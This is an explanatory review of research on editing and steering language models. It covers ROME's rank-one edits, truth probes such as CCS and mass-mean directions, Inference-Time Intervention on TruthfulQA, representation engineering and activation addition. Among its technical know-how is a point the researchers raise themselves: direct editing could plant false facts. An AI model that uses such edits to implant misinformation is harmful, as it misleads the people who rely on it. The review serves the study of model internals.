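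An edit also works in only one direction. GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and changing both takes two edits. This is because the key comes from the subject's name. A prompt that starts from Seattle produces a different key, for which the matrix returns nearly the same value as before. The researchers tested only associations between a subject and an object, not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

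The researchers were most concerned about what the model adds to an edited fact. After an edit that made Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had a philosophy degree from the university there and a doctorate linked to Tübingen. After the edit about Pierre Curie, it wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. An edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 led the model to describe the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The term that compares predictions for "{subject} is a" is meant to keep an edit from changing what the subject is, but it did not always succeed. GPT-J kept the subject's identity better than GPT-2 XL. The invented details often fit the new fact well, so a reader could easily mistake them for real information. The researchers warned that people could use direct editing to plant misinformation, and advised against treating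 language models as an authoritative source of facts in critical settings.

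## Truth directions and Inference-Time Intervention, 2022 to 2023

ROME edits one subject at a time. To make a model more truthful in general, researchers need something in its activations that separates true statements from false ones on any topic. The simplest candidate is a direction, a vector *θ* along which activations for true statements lie further, on average, than activations for false ones. An activation's dot product with *θ* would then score the statement's truth, and adding a positive multiple of *θ* would push the activation towards the true side. Several groups reported such directions in 2022 and 2023, but researchers disagreed about whether the directions marked truth or something correlated with it in the data.

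### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labeled answers. Labels come from people, so a method that needs them is hard to apply to questions that people cannot check. CCS instead uses the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

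Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" ($x^+$) and once by "No" ($x^-$), and save the model's activations at the last token of each version. The most obvious difference between the two vectors is the final word. To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then converts each adjusted vector $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true:

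$$p(x) = \text{sigmoid}(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

Training adjusts *θ* and *b* to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also minimize this term, so the second term encourages confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is 0.25 if the probe gives 0.5 to both, and 1.45 if it gives 0.9 to both.

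The CCS loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored CCS with both labellings and kept the better one, so its accuracy could not fall below 50%.

They tested six models on ten datasets but left T0 out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the test data. CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for a bias towards one answer, was right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Only some of the datasets contain factual questions. Others involve judging whether a film review is positive or what a text is about, so "true" often only means that a label fits a text.

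The most suggestive evidence that a model can represent the truth internally while outputting falsehoods came from misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But most of the other models were not misled at all, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect to wrongly answered ones. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the prefix may have lowered accuracy simply because it was unusual text.

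### The objection that CCS finds other features

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question satisfies the consistency rule perfectly. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would satisfy it. For example, a probe could output $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, where *h* is 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 if it does not. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero even though the probe detects only whether the number of letters is even.

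The theorem does not show that a linear probe could compute such a property from real activations, or that training would find it. In practice, what CCS finds depends on which feature stands out most in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, which is the final word, and that CCS then implicitly assumes the next most prominent one is knowledge.

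Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption by adding a distracting word, either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, to each film-review prompt they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS then classified the reviews' sentiment no better than chance. Many of its probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead detected which word had been added, with 100% accuracy.

That dataset was artificial, so they also tried something closer to ordinary text by including a sentence that gave the opinion of a character named Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt showed only that Alice always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism, without giving her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answers for companies but remained accurate on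 other topics.

These probes may not track Alice's beliefs as such. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the explicit version, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the final "positive" or "negative" matches the word in her opinion. Their broader worry, which does not depend on this detail, is that adding more rules of logic to the loss would not necessarily single out the model's own knowledge. Representing what various people believe should help a model predict internet text, and each person's beliefs are roughly as consistent as the truth.

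The consistency rule may not have contributed much. Burns and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that ignores the rule and finds the direction along which data vary most. PCA reached 70.1% when applied to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" vectors, and CCS reached 71.2%. The useful part of the method was therefore probably the pairing of texts that differ in a single respect, which several later steering methods also use.

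Probes trained with labels did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Labels keep a probe from tracking an irrelevant feature, such as whether "banana" or "shed" was added to the prompt, but they require someone who knows the answers.

### The Geometry of Truth

A probe trained on labelled statements can learn any feature that correlates with truth in its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that one early set of truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, therefore built datasets to separate truth from features that usually accompany it. Each dataset used simple statements on a single template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]" or "*x* is larger than *y*". They also made negated versions of some datasets.

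The negated statements separate truth from plausibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 across the negated city statements and +0.85 across the ordinary ones. A probe that only detects likely text should therefore fail on the negated statements.

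Marks and Tegmark used a variant of causal tracing to find where LLaMA-2-13B represents truth. They ran "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" through the model and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run about Toronto. The replacements affected the model's output at the city's name, at the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model already had its answer. Marks and Tegmark concluded that activations around the full stop summarise the statement, including whether it is true.

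When Marks and Tegmark plotted these activations for the two larger LLaMA-2 models, true and false statements formed separate groups, but the direction of separation sometimes depended on the kind of statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, and the directions for city statements and their negations were nearly at right angles in some layers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent something closer to whether two things go together, and that a more general notion of truth emerges as models get larger.

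### Classifying and shifting need different directions

The usual way to find a truth direction from labelled data is logistic regression, which looks for the best boundary between two groups. Marks and Tegmark propose something simpler, which they call mass-mean probing. Take the average activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtract that of the false ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

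This is the direction that ITI and several later methods use for steering, and a small example shows why it can work better than the direction of a good classifier. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, that false statements average (0, 0), and that true ones average (3, 0). Within each group, some unrelated feature makes the coordinates rise and fall together, so that their covariance matrix is

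$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For bell-shaped data, the best linear classifier uses the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, which is (2, −1) here. It subtracts the second coordinate because a high value there suggests that the unrelated feature has raised the first one too. This helps with classification, but turning an average false statement into an average true one takes a shift of (3, 0). A shift along (2, −1) would also lower the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with truth. The inverse matrix serves much the same purpose as $C^{-1}$ in ROME's formula, which keeps an edit from disturbing other keys.

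Marks and Tegmark then tested whether shifting activations changes how the model labels a statement. They gave it two labelled examples and a third statement without a label, such as one about the meaning of a Spanish word, and compared the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next word. They added *θ* to the activations around the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted *θ* if it was true. They scaled *θ* so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gave the same probe output as the average activation for true ones.

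Write *D* for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), and mark the shifted run with a star. The normalised indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D^*_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

A value of 0 means the shift had no effect, and a value of 1 means the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as it does true ones. If *D* is −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, and the shift raises *D* for false statements to +0.42, the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85.

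The table shows the effects on statements about Spanish words. The first three directions come from statements about cities and their negations, so this tests whether they work on another topic. The last direction comes from text with no factual content, sorted only by whether its final token was likely or unlikely.

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
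|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means, likely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

All three truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but on the smaller model, adding the difference-of-means direction to the activations had a much larger effect than adding the other two. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well its direction steers a model. On the larger model, the difference-of-means direction kept its advantage only for making the model treat false statements as true.

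The last row weakens the result somewhat. A direction that separates likely from unlikely text was a bad truth classifier on many datasets, but it still had over 80% of the truth direction's effect in making the model treat false statements as true. Truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements, so their effects cannot be fully separated on this dataset. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using simple, uncontroversial statements. That matters for TruthfulQA, whose questions target commonly believed falsehoods.

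### How TruthfulQA scores an answer

TruthfulQA is both the source of ITI's directions and the main test of the method. Lin and colleagues tried draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, superstitions and weather, and come with lists of true and false reference answers.

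In the main task, a model writes its own answers. Human judges originally scored these, but most later work uses GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on about 22,000 labelled answers. GPT-judge agreed with human judges on 90 to 96% of answers from models whose answers were not in its training data. A second fine-tuned model scores whether an answer is informative.

Li and colleagues multiply the share of true answers by the share of informative answers to get a single score. A model that answers "I have no comment" to everything therefore scores poorly, but the product only estimates the share of answers that are both true and informative. If 60% of answers are true and 60% are informative, the product is 36%, although the real overlap could be from 20% to 60%.

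TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, in which the model writes nothing. The evaluator calculates the probability of each reference answer separately, and the model passes if the most probable one is true. Many later papers have instead shown the model all the options together, which lets it guess by comparing them. False options are often paraphrases of each other, so the option that differs from the rest tends to be right. TurnTrout (2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules of this kind could theoretically reach 79.6% without seeing the question. In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a version with one true and one false option per question, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They found that models scored similarly on the old and new versions, which suggests that few had used the shortcut. The shortcut does not affect ITI's multiple-choice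 figures, because they come from separately calculated probabilities.

A different weakness is relevant to ITI. According to *judging by the cover*, an audit of TruthfulQA, 25% of the benchmark's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is unsurprising because the questions invite false beliefs. But a direction calculated from these answers may partly represent a negative style of reply, such as "No, nothing happens", rather than truth.

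### The intervention step by step

Li and colleagues first pair each question with each of its reference answers, on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false, which gives 5,918 labelled pairs. They run each pair through LLaMA-7B, an early-2023 model from Meta, and record the output of every attention head at the last token. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head outputs a vector of 128 numbers.

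Inference-Time Intervention trained a separate probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true question-answer pairs from false ones, using four fifths of the data for training and the rest to measure accuracy. Many heads did no better than chance. The best, the 18th head in layer 14, reached 83.3%. Always guessing "false" would be right about 56% of the time, because the false answers outnumber the true ones. A single probe that read all the heads together reached 84.4%, so the best head alone held nearly as much usable information as the whole set.

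The researchers rank the heads by probe accuracy and keep the best 48, or about 5%. For each of these, they calculate the direction $\theta_h$ from the mean of the false activations to the mean of the true ones, and the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the activations along that direction. They use the probes only to select the heads.

Li and colleagues' formula for the shifted residual stream, here in simpler notation, leaves out the MLP layers:

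$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_h\,(z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h)$$

Here $z_h$ is the output of head *h* in layer *l* before the shift, and the matrix $Q_h$ maps the shifted output back into the residual stream. The shift $\alpha\sigma\theta$ is zero for heads outside the chosen 48, and the method applies it again for every token the model generates. Since the shift doesn't depend on the question, it is equivalent to adding one constant vector per layer. This takes almost no computation, and Li and colleagues could also write the vector into the model's bias weights.

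Li and colleagues chose the number of heads *K* and the strength *α* by trying a range of values, and had no theoretical argument for either choice. They used 5% of the questions to find the directions and another 5% to check the results, 81 questions in all. The combined score first rose and then fell as the intervention grew stronger. After weighing several measures, they settled on *K* = 48 and *α* = 15.

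When Li and colleagues moved the same heads by 20 standard deviations in random directions, rather than 15 in the chosen directions, the model hardly changed. Its combined score was 31.2%, compared with 30.5% without intervention, and its predictions on ordinary text stayed almost the same. They take this to mean that no single head can do much damage, but that pushing many heads in a coordinated way can change how the model answers.

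### Results on LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

In the first comparison, on LLaMA-7B, every method could use only 5% of the questions, about 40. For Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built on LLaMA-7B, the researchers found heads and directions on half the questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The last two columns measure the effect on ordinary web text. Cross-entropy (CE) is higher when the model predicts the text less well, and KL measures how far its predictions diverge from the original ones.

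| Model and method | Questions used | True × informative | True | Multiple choice | CE | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-7B** | none | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 2.16 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 5% | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| Few-shot prompting | 5% | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 | – | – |
| ITI | 5% | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 5% | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 | – | – |
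| **Alpaca** | none | 32.5 | 32.7 | 27.8 | 2.56 | 0 |
| ITI | half | 65.1 | 66.6 | 31.9 | 2.92 | 0.61 |
| **Vicuna** | none | 51.5 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 2.63 | 0 |
| ITI | half | 74.0 | 88.6 | 38.9 | 3.36 | 1.41 |

ITI raised LLaMA-7B's combined score by 13 points, more than fine-tuning on the same questions did. Few-shot prompting, which only involves putting example questions and answers before the new question, did better still. It was therefore the better choice for anyone who had 40 solved questions and just wanted truer answers from LLaMA-7B. Adding ITI to the few-shot prompt raised the score by another 1.9 points.

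ITI's best-known result is raising Alpaca's TruthfulQA score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The directions used for steering came from half of the benchmark, roughly 400 questions, and the paper did not compare this result with few-shot prompting. The test questions were held out, but the same small group of people had written them to target the same kind of mistake.

Multiple-choice accuracy on LLaMA-7B barely changed in the first comparison, from 25.7% to 25.9%. With directions from half of the questions and a strength of 20, it rose to 28.8%. With little data, ITI changed what the model wrote much more than it changed which of the given answers the model assigned the highest probability. That would fit a shift in answering style, such as more denials and more caution, better than a general reordering of true and false claims, although the small sample could also explain the result.

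The choice of direction made a large difference. With half of the questions and the best strength for each direction, the difference of means scored 42.3% on LLaMA-7B, compared with 34.8% for the probe's own direction, 33.4% for a direction from CCS and 31.2% for a random one. Marks and Tegmark later found the same ranking on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 when turning false statements into true ones. Restricting the intervention to a few heads also helped, as shifting all heads scored 35.4% at best. Selecting individual numbers across all heads, instead of whole heads, made 55.3% of answers true, but the combined score was only 39.2% and cross-entropy rose to 4.01.

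These models and their scores are now obsolete. By January 2025, Evans and colleagues judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on their two-option version. They also found that larger models no longer did worse, and attributed much of the change to post-training. The ITI results are still useful for comparing methods under the same conditions.

### What steered answers look like

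Li and colleagues published the model's answers to every question with and without ITI, which helps to interpret the averages. The model answered 9 of the 22 questions on superstitions truthfully without ITI and 17 with it. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it predicted seven years of bad luck without ITI, but with ITI it replied that the pieces will break. On the 17 weather questions, where a good answer requires some geography, the number of true answers rose from 2 to 6.

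Some of the improvements are doubtful. One steered answer counted as true was that stepping on cracks in the pavement may break your leg. Another was that winters in London and New York are similar, although the reference answer is that New York is colder and snowier. In a blind check on LLaMA-7B's answers, the researchers found that GPT-judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and slightly underestimated informativeness.

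Other answers changed but were still wrong. When asked where it never stops raining, the unsteered model named the rain forest and the steered model named the desert. The correct answer is that no such place exists. ITI can make a model less likely to repeat a familiar claim, but it does not supply the correct fact.

### "I have no comment" and other costs

Li and colleagues prompted the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain of the answer, and the prompt included an example of this reply to a question about the square root of a banana. The reply counts as truthful, and as they increased *α*, the model gave it more often and its truthfulness rate rose. The combined score eventually falls because, beyond some value of *α*, the model becomes more truthful mostly by answering fewer questions.

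Dividing the combined score in the results table by the truthfulness rate gives the share of informative answers, and so an estimate of the size of this effect. The share fell from about 97% to 89% for LLaMA-7B and from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna, but by only one or two points for Alpaca. Most of the gain in truthfulness therefore did not come from refusing to answer, though the loss for Vicuna was noticeable. Li and colleagues leave the balance to the user, who can raise *α* if false answers are the greater concern and lower it if unhelpful answers are.

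The intervention also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy rose from 2.16 to 2.48. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among) rose from about 8.7 to 11.9, while Vicuna's doubled from about 14 to 29. Li and colleagues describe these increases as relatively low, which is fair for LLaMA-7B but understates the change in Vicuna. Fine-tuning did not cause a similar increase, because the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the training.

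### Gains on other benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested whether the directions work outside TruthfulQA by applying them unchanged to three other benchmarks. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and TriviaQA consists of quiz questions. For each question in these two sets, they had GPT-4 write a plausible false answer and checked whether the model gave the true answer a higher probability. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2%.

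These gains are small, and none of the three tests required the model to produce a correct answer by itself. Guessing between two candidates gets half of the questions right, so LLaMA-7B was slightly below chance on Natural Questions before the intervention and slightly above it afterwards. The results still suggest that ITI did not damage the model's factual knowledge.

The gain on MMLU did not carry over to the next version of LLaMA. Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) reran ITI on LLaMA-2-7B in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, and the model scored 38.5% on MMLU with or without it, using a multiple-choice score like TruthfulQA's. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 40.3% on ARC, a set of science questions, and rose from 27.3% to 30.5% on OpenBookQA. They confirmed a modest improvement on TruthfulQA, from 33.5% to 36.4% in multiple choice. Their own variant reached 50.2% on that test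 by choosing heads with small neural networks instead of linear probes and by averaging activations over several tokens. It gained much less on the other benchmarks, about 2 to 7 points over the unmodified model.

### Representation engineering and contrastive activation addition

Two related methods from later in 2023 steer the residual stream instead of selected heads and are meant to change a wider range of behaviour than truthfulness alone.

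*Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a general procedure for finding a direction for a concept such as honesty. It collects activations from pairs of texts, takes the difference within each pair, and applies PCA to the differences. The first component is the "reading vector" *v*. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. To control the model, a user can add *v* to the activations *R*, as ITI does, or remove whatever lies along it:

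$$R' = R - \frac{R^{\top}v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

A stronger version calculates a new vector for every input by running the model on that input with two opposing prompts and taking the difference in activations. This takes extra computation for each answer, so the paper also proposes training a small set of additional weights to reproduce the effect.

Used as a classifier, the reading vector picked the true answer on multiple-choice TruthfulQA 69.8% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model. The usual method, comparing answer probabilities, was right 29.9% of the time. *Representation Engineering* attributes most of this gap to dishonesty, which it defines as asserting something other than what the model believes. Truthfulness is instead a matter of whether the assertion matches the facts. The diagnosis goes further than the evidence, because the most probable continuation of a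 text is not quite an assertion. Prompting the same model to rate how truthful each answer was raised accuracy to 59.2%, without access to its activations.

Contrastive activation addition is closer to ITI in its arithmetic. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, use multiple-choice questions in which one option shows a behaviour and the other its opposite. They append the letter of each option in turn, record the residual stream at that letter in one layer, and average the differences:

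$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in\mathcal{D}} a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n)$$

Here *p* is the question, $c_p$ and $c_n$ are the letters of the two options, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer *L*. The two texts differ by a single token, so most unrelated features cancel out. During generation, the researchers add a multiple of *v* at every token after the prompt. Computing a vector takes less than five minutes on one graphics card and doesn't require searching for suitable heads. The best layer was 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one.

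Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours, two of them related to truthfulness. On the larger model, subtracting a "hallucination" vector lowered the average probability of the hallucinating option from 0.54 to 0.42 on 50 test questions, and adding it raised the probability to 0.78. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability slightly, to 0.60. Large multipliers on the vectors made the written answers worse, so the researchers limited their size.

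## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it, 2023

ROME and ITI both look for the components that carry the relevant information, then intervene there. The rationale for ROME is that causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, so an edit should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that tracing a fact barely helps in choosing which layer to edit.

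In GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 and MEMIT edits several layers in the same region. Hase and colleagues started from the observation that both methods could change many facts whose largest tracing effects were in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

### A fact-by-fact test

The researchers took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, because a fact that the model doesn't know has no location to find. They then measured two quantities for each fact at nine layers between the first and the last. One was the tracing effect, the fraction of the lost probability that came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers. The other was the rewrite score, which compares the rise in the false object's probability after a ROME edit with the largest rise possible:

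$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}[o^*] - P[o^*]}{1 - P[o^*]}$$

An edit that raises the false object from 2% to 51% scores 0.5.

Facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there than facts with a small one (correlation −0.13). If the inference behind ROME were right, they would have been easier to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

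Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores was explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect. Layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

Much of the 94.7% of variance explained by the choice of layer probably comes from edits failing at the last layer, because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Such high scores also left little variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion doesn't depend on them. On paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised that by just 2.4 percentage points.

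Another possible explanation is that most facts occupy so many layers that an edit at any layer changes part of them. To check this, the researchers picked 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these, tracing raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

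### Five versions of the editing problem

Tracing restores a true answer after noise has damaged the subject, while ROME inserts a false answer for an undamaged subject. Because of this difference, Hase and colleagues compared the standard editing problem, which they call error injection, with four variants, some closer to tracing. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", with Spain as the true answer.

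They tried each version with ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. The last column shows the largest increase, across these methods, in the percentage of variance explained when the tracing effect was added to the choice of layer as a predictor.

| Version | Subject | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | clean | make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
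| Tracing reversal | clean | make the model's answer for the noisy subject more likely | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | clean | make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | clean | make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | noisy | make "Spain" more likely | 3.2 |

Fact forcing differs from fact amplification only in the noise, so the noise must account for the stronger link. This is probably because the edit then replaces information that the noise destroyed, as the restored activation does in a tracing run. Even here the link was small and appeared mainly with fine-tuning; with ROME, tracing added 0.3 points. Fact forcing also has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to answer questions about subjects hidden by noise. The result for erasure matters more, because knowing where a model stores a fact ought to help with deleting it.

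### Averages and individual facts

These findings are consistent with the measurements in the ROME paper, which compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Suppose that most facts trace to layer 6 and some to layer 18, but that all of them are easiest to edit at layer 6. The average tracing effect and the average edit success would then both peak at layer 6, although tracing a particular fact would not help anyone choose where to edit it. In practice, then, it is better to use the same early-to-middle layer for every fact than to choose a layer from each fact's trace.

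The best layer to edit also depends on how success is measured. Hase and colleagues checked how well edited models still predicted text that the original model had written about the subject, as a rough measure of whether edits preserved the subject's other properties. Later layers generally did better on this measure, but not on the others. Including it in the overall score moved the best layers slightly towards the middle of the model.

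Hase and colleagues acknowledge that tracing has been more useful for choosing which token to edit, because ROME does work best at the subject's last token. They add that this, too, is a comparison of averages. Park and Jo also found that edits to two diffusion models worked best at the subject's last token, fairly well at its first, and much less well after the subject.

The peak in GPT-2 XL depends heavily on noise, which is a separate reason to doubt that tracing can pick out a single layer. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping the subject wherever possible. Their best evidence against noise comes from a task in which GPT-2 must identify which of two people received something. Restoring one group of attention heads fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise, which suggests that the noise had damaged other parts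 of the mechanism too. Hase and colleagues used noise and zeroing, so their results don't rule out that traces based on swaps would predict edit success better.

The wording of a prompt can also move the peak. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", and to layers 12 and 20 with two other phrasings. This is only one fact, but it shows the difficulty of choosing one layer for an edit that has to work for every phrasing.

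### Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override the information a model gathers at earlier or later layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They leave this as a hypothesis and point out a difficulty with it. Rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, contrary to what Meng and colleagues had assumed, so the layer at which information enters the residual stream should matter.

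*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) offers a more specific mechanism. The matrix that ROME edits has far fewer outputs than inputs, so it must ignore many directions in its input. Suppose the input activation has only two numbers, and is (0, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (2, 0) for the Colosseum. The first number differs between the subjects, but the matrix ignores it. The second could change the model's answer, but it is zero for both subjects.

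Copying the Colosseum's whole activation into the Eiffel Tower prompt changes nothing, because the two differ only in the number that the matrix ignores. Now copy only the part that lies along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$(0,0) + \left(\sqrt{2} - 0\right)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1,1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and the model may answer "Rome". The intervention has activated a pathway that the model was not using. Someone who saw only the changed answer would wrongly conclude that this layer normally carries the tower's location.

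Makelov and colleagues found such directions in experiments on real facts. Changing the activation along a single direction often switched the answer, but the effect vanished when they removed the part that the matrix ignores. Copying the whole activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that an intervention of this kind closely approximates a ROME edit across a wide range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers. When they removed the ignored part from this intervention, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

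A rank-one edit therefore needs only an input that identifies the subject and an output that can push the model towards the new answer. A middle layer can provide both even if it never stored the fact. This explanation matches ROME only approximately, so it shows how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact but does not prove that every edit works this way.

The same problem affects ITI. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) steered 16 of Alpaca's 1,024 attention heads. With ITI's own vectors, the heads with the most accurate truth probes did far better than random ones, which seems to show that those heads matter for truthfulness. But when the researchers trained the best intervention they could find for each set of heads, using TruthfulQA's true answers as examples to prefer and its false answers as examples to avoid, random heads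 often did as well as the selected ones. Both came close to the result of training the attention output weights in every layer.

Wang and Veitch picked 24 heads at random and steered each one alone. Five matched the full training, and none of those five had an accurate truth probe. The trained interventions are more flexible than ITI because their strength varies with the input, so ITI's probes may still be a good way to find heads where a constant shift works. But successful steering at those heads is very weak evidence that the model represents truth there and nowhere else.

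### Recall in several steps

The mismatch between tracing and editing led other researchers to study how a model retrieves a fact, not only where it stores one. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked parts of the computation in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it had answered correctly. One of their examples is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

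Their account has three steps:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many properties of the subject. When the researchers converted this vector into words, the top candidates for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". In later layers, close to half of the top 50 words were related to the subject. Switching off early MLP layers cut this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.
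2. The last token of the prompt collects information about the relation, here ownership. Blocking its access to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%.
3. In higher layers, attention heads at the last token pick out the requested property from the enriched subject. Blocking access to the subject at this stage lowered the probability by up to 60%.

To see which components perform the third step, Geva and colleagues checked whether the top word in a layer's contribution was already the final answer. This happened in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts and in at least one MLP layer for 31.3%. The right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before attention heads extracted it, so the heads do more than copy the most prominent property. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, a head's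 weights linked the subject to the answer, so attention weights also hold some factual associations. Converting intermediate vectors into words is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the experiments that blocked attention don't rely on it.

This account makes the override hypothesis easier to understand. If later attention heads read whatever the subject's vector contains, a strong enough signal for "Rome" could determine what they extract, whichever layer added it. The original association may survive elsewhere, and testing only the edited answer would not detect it.

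### Editing the lookup stage

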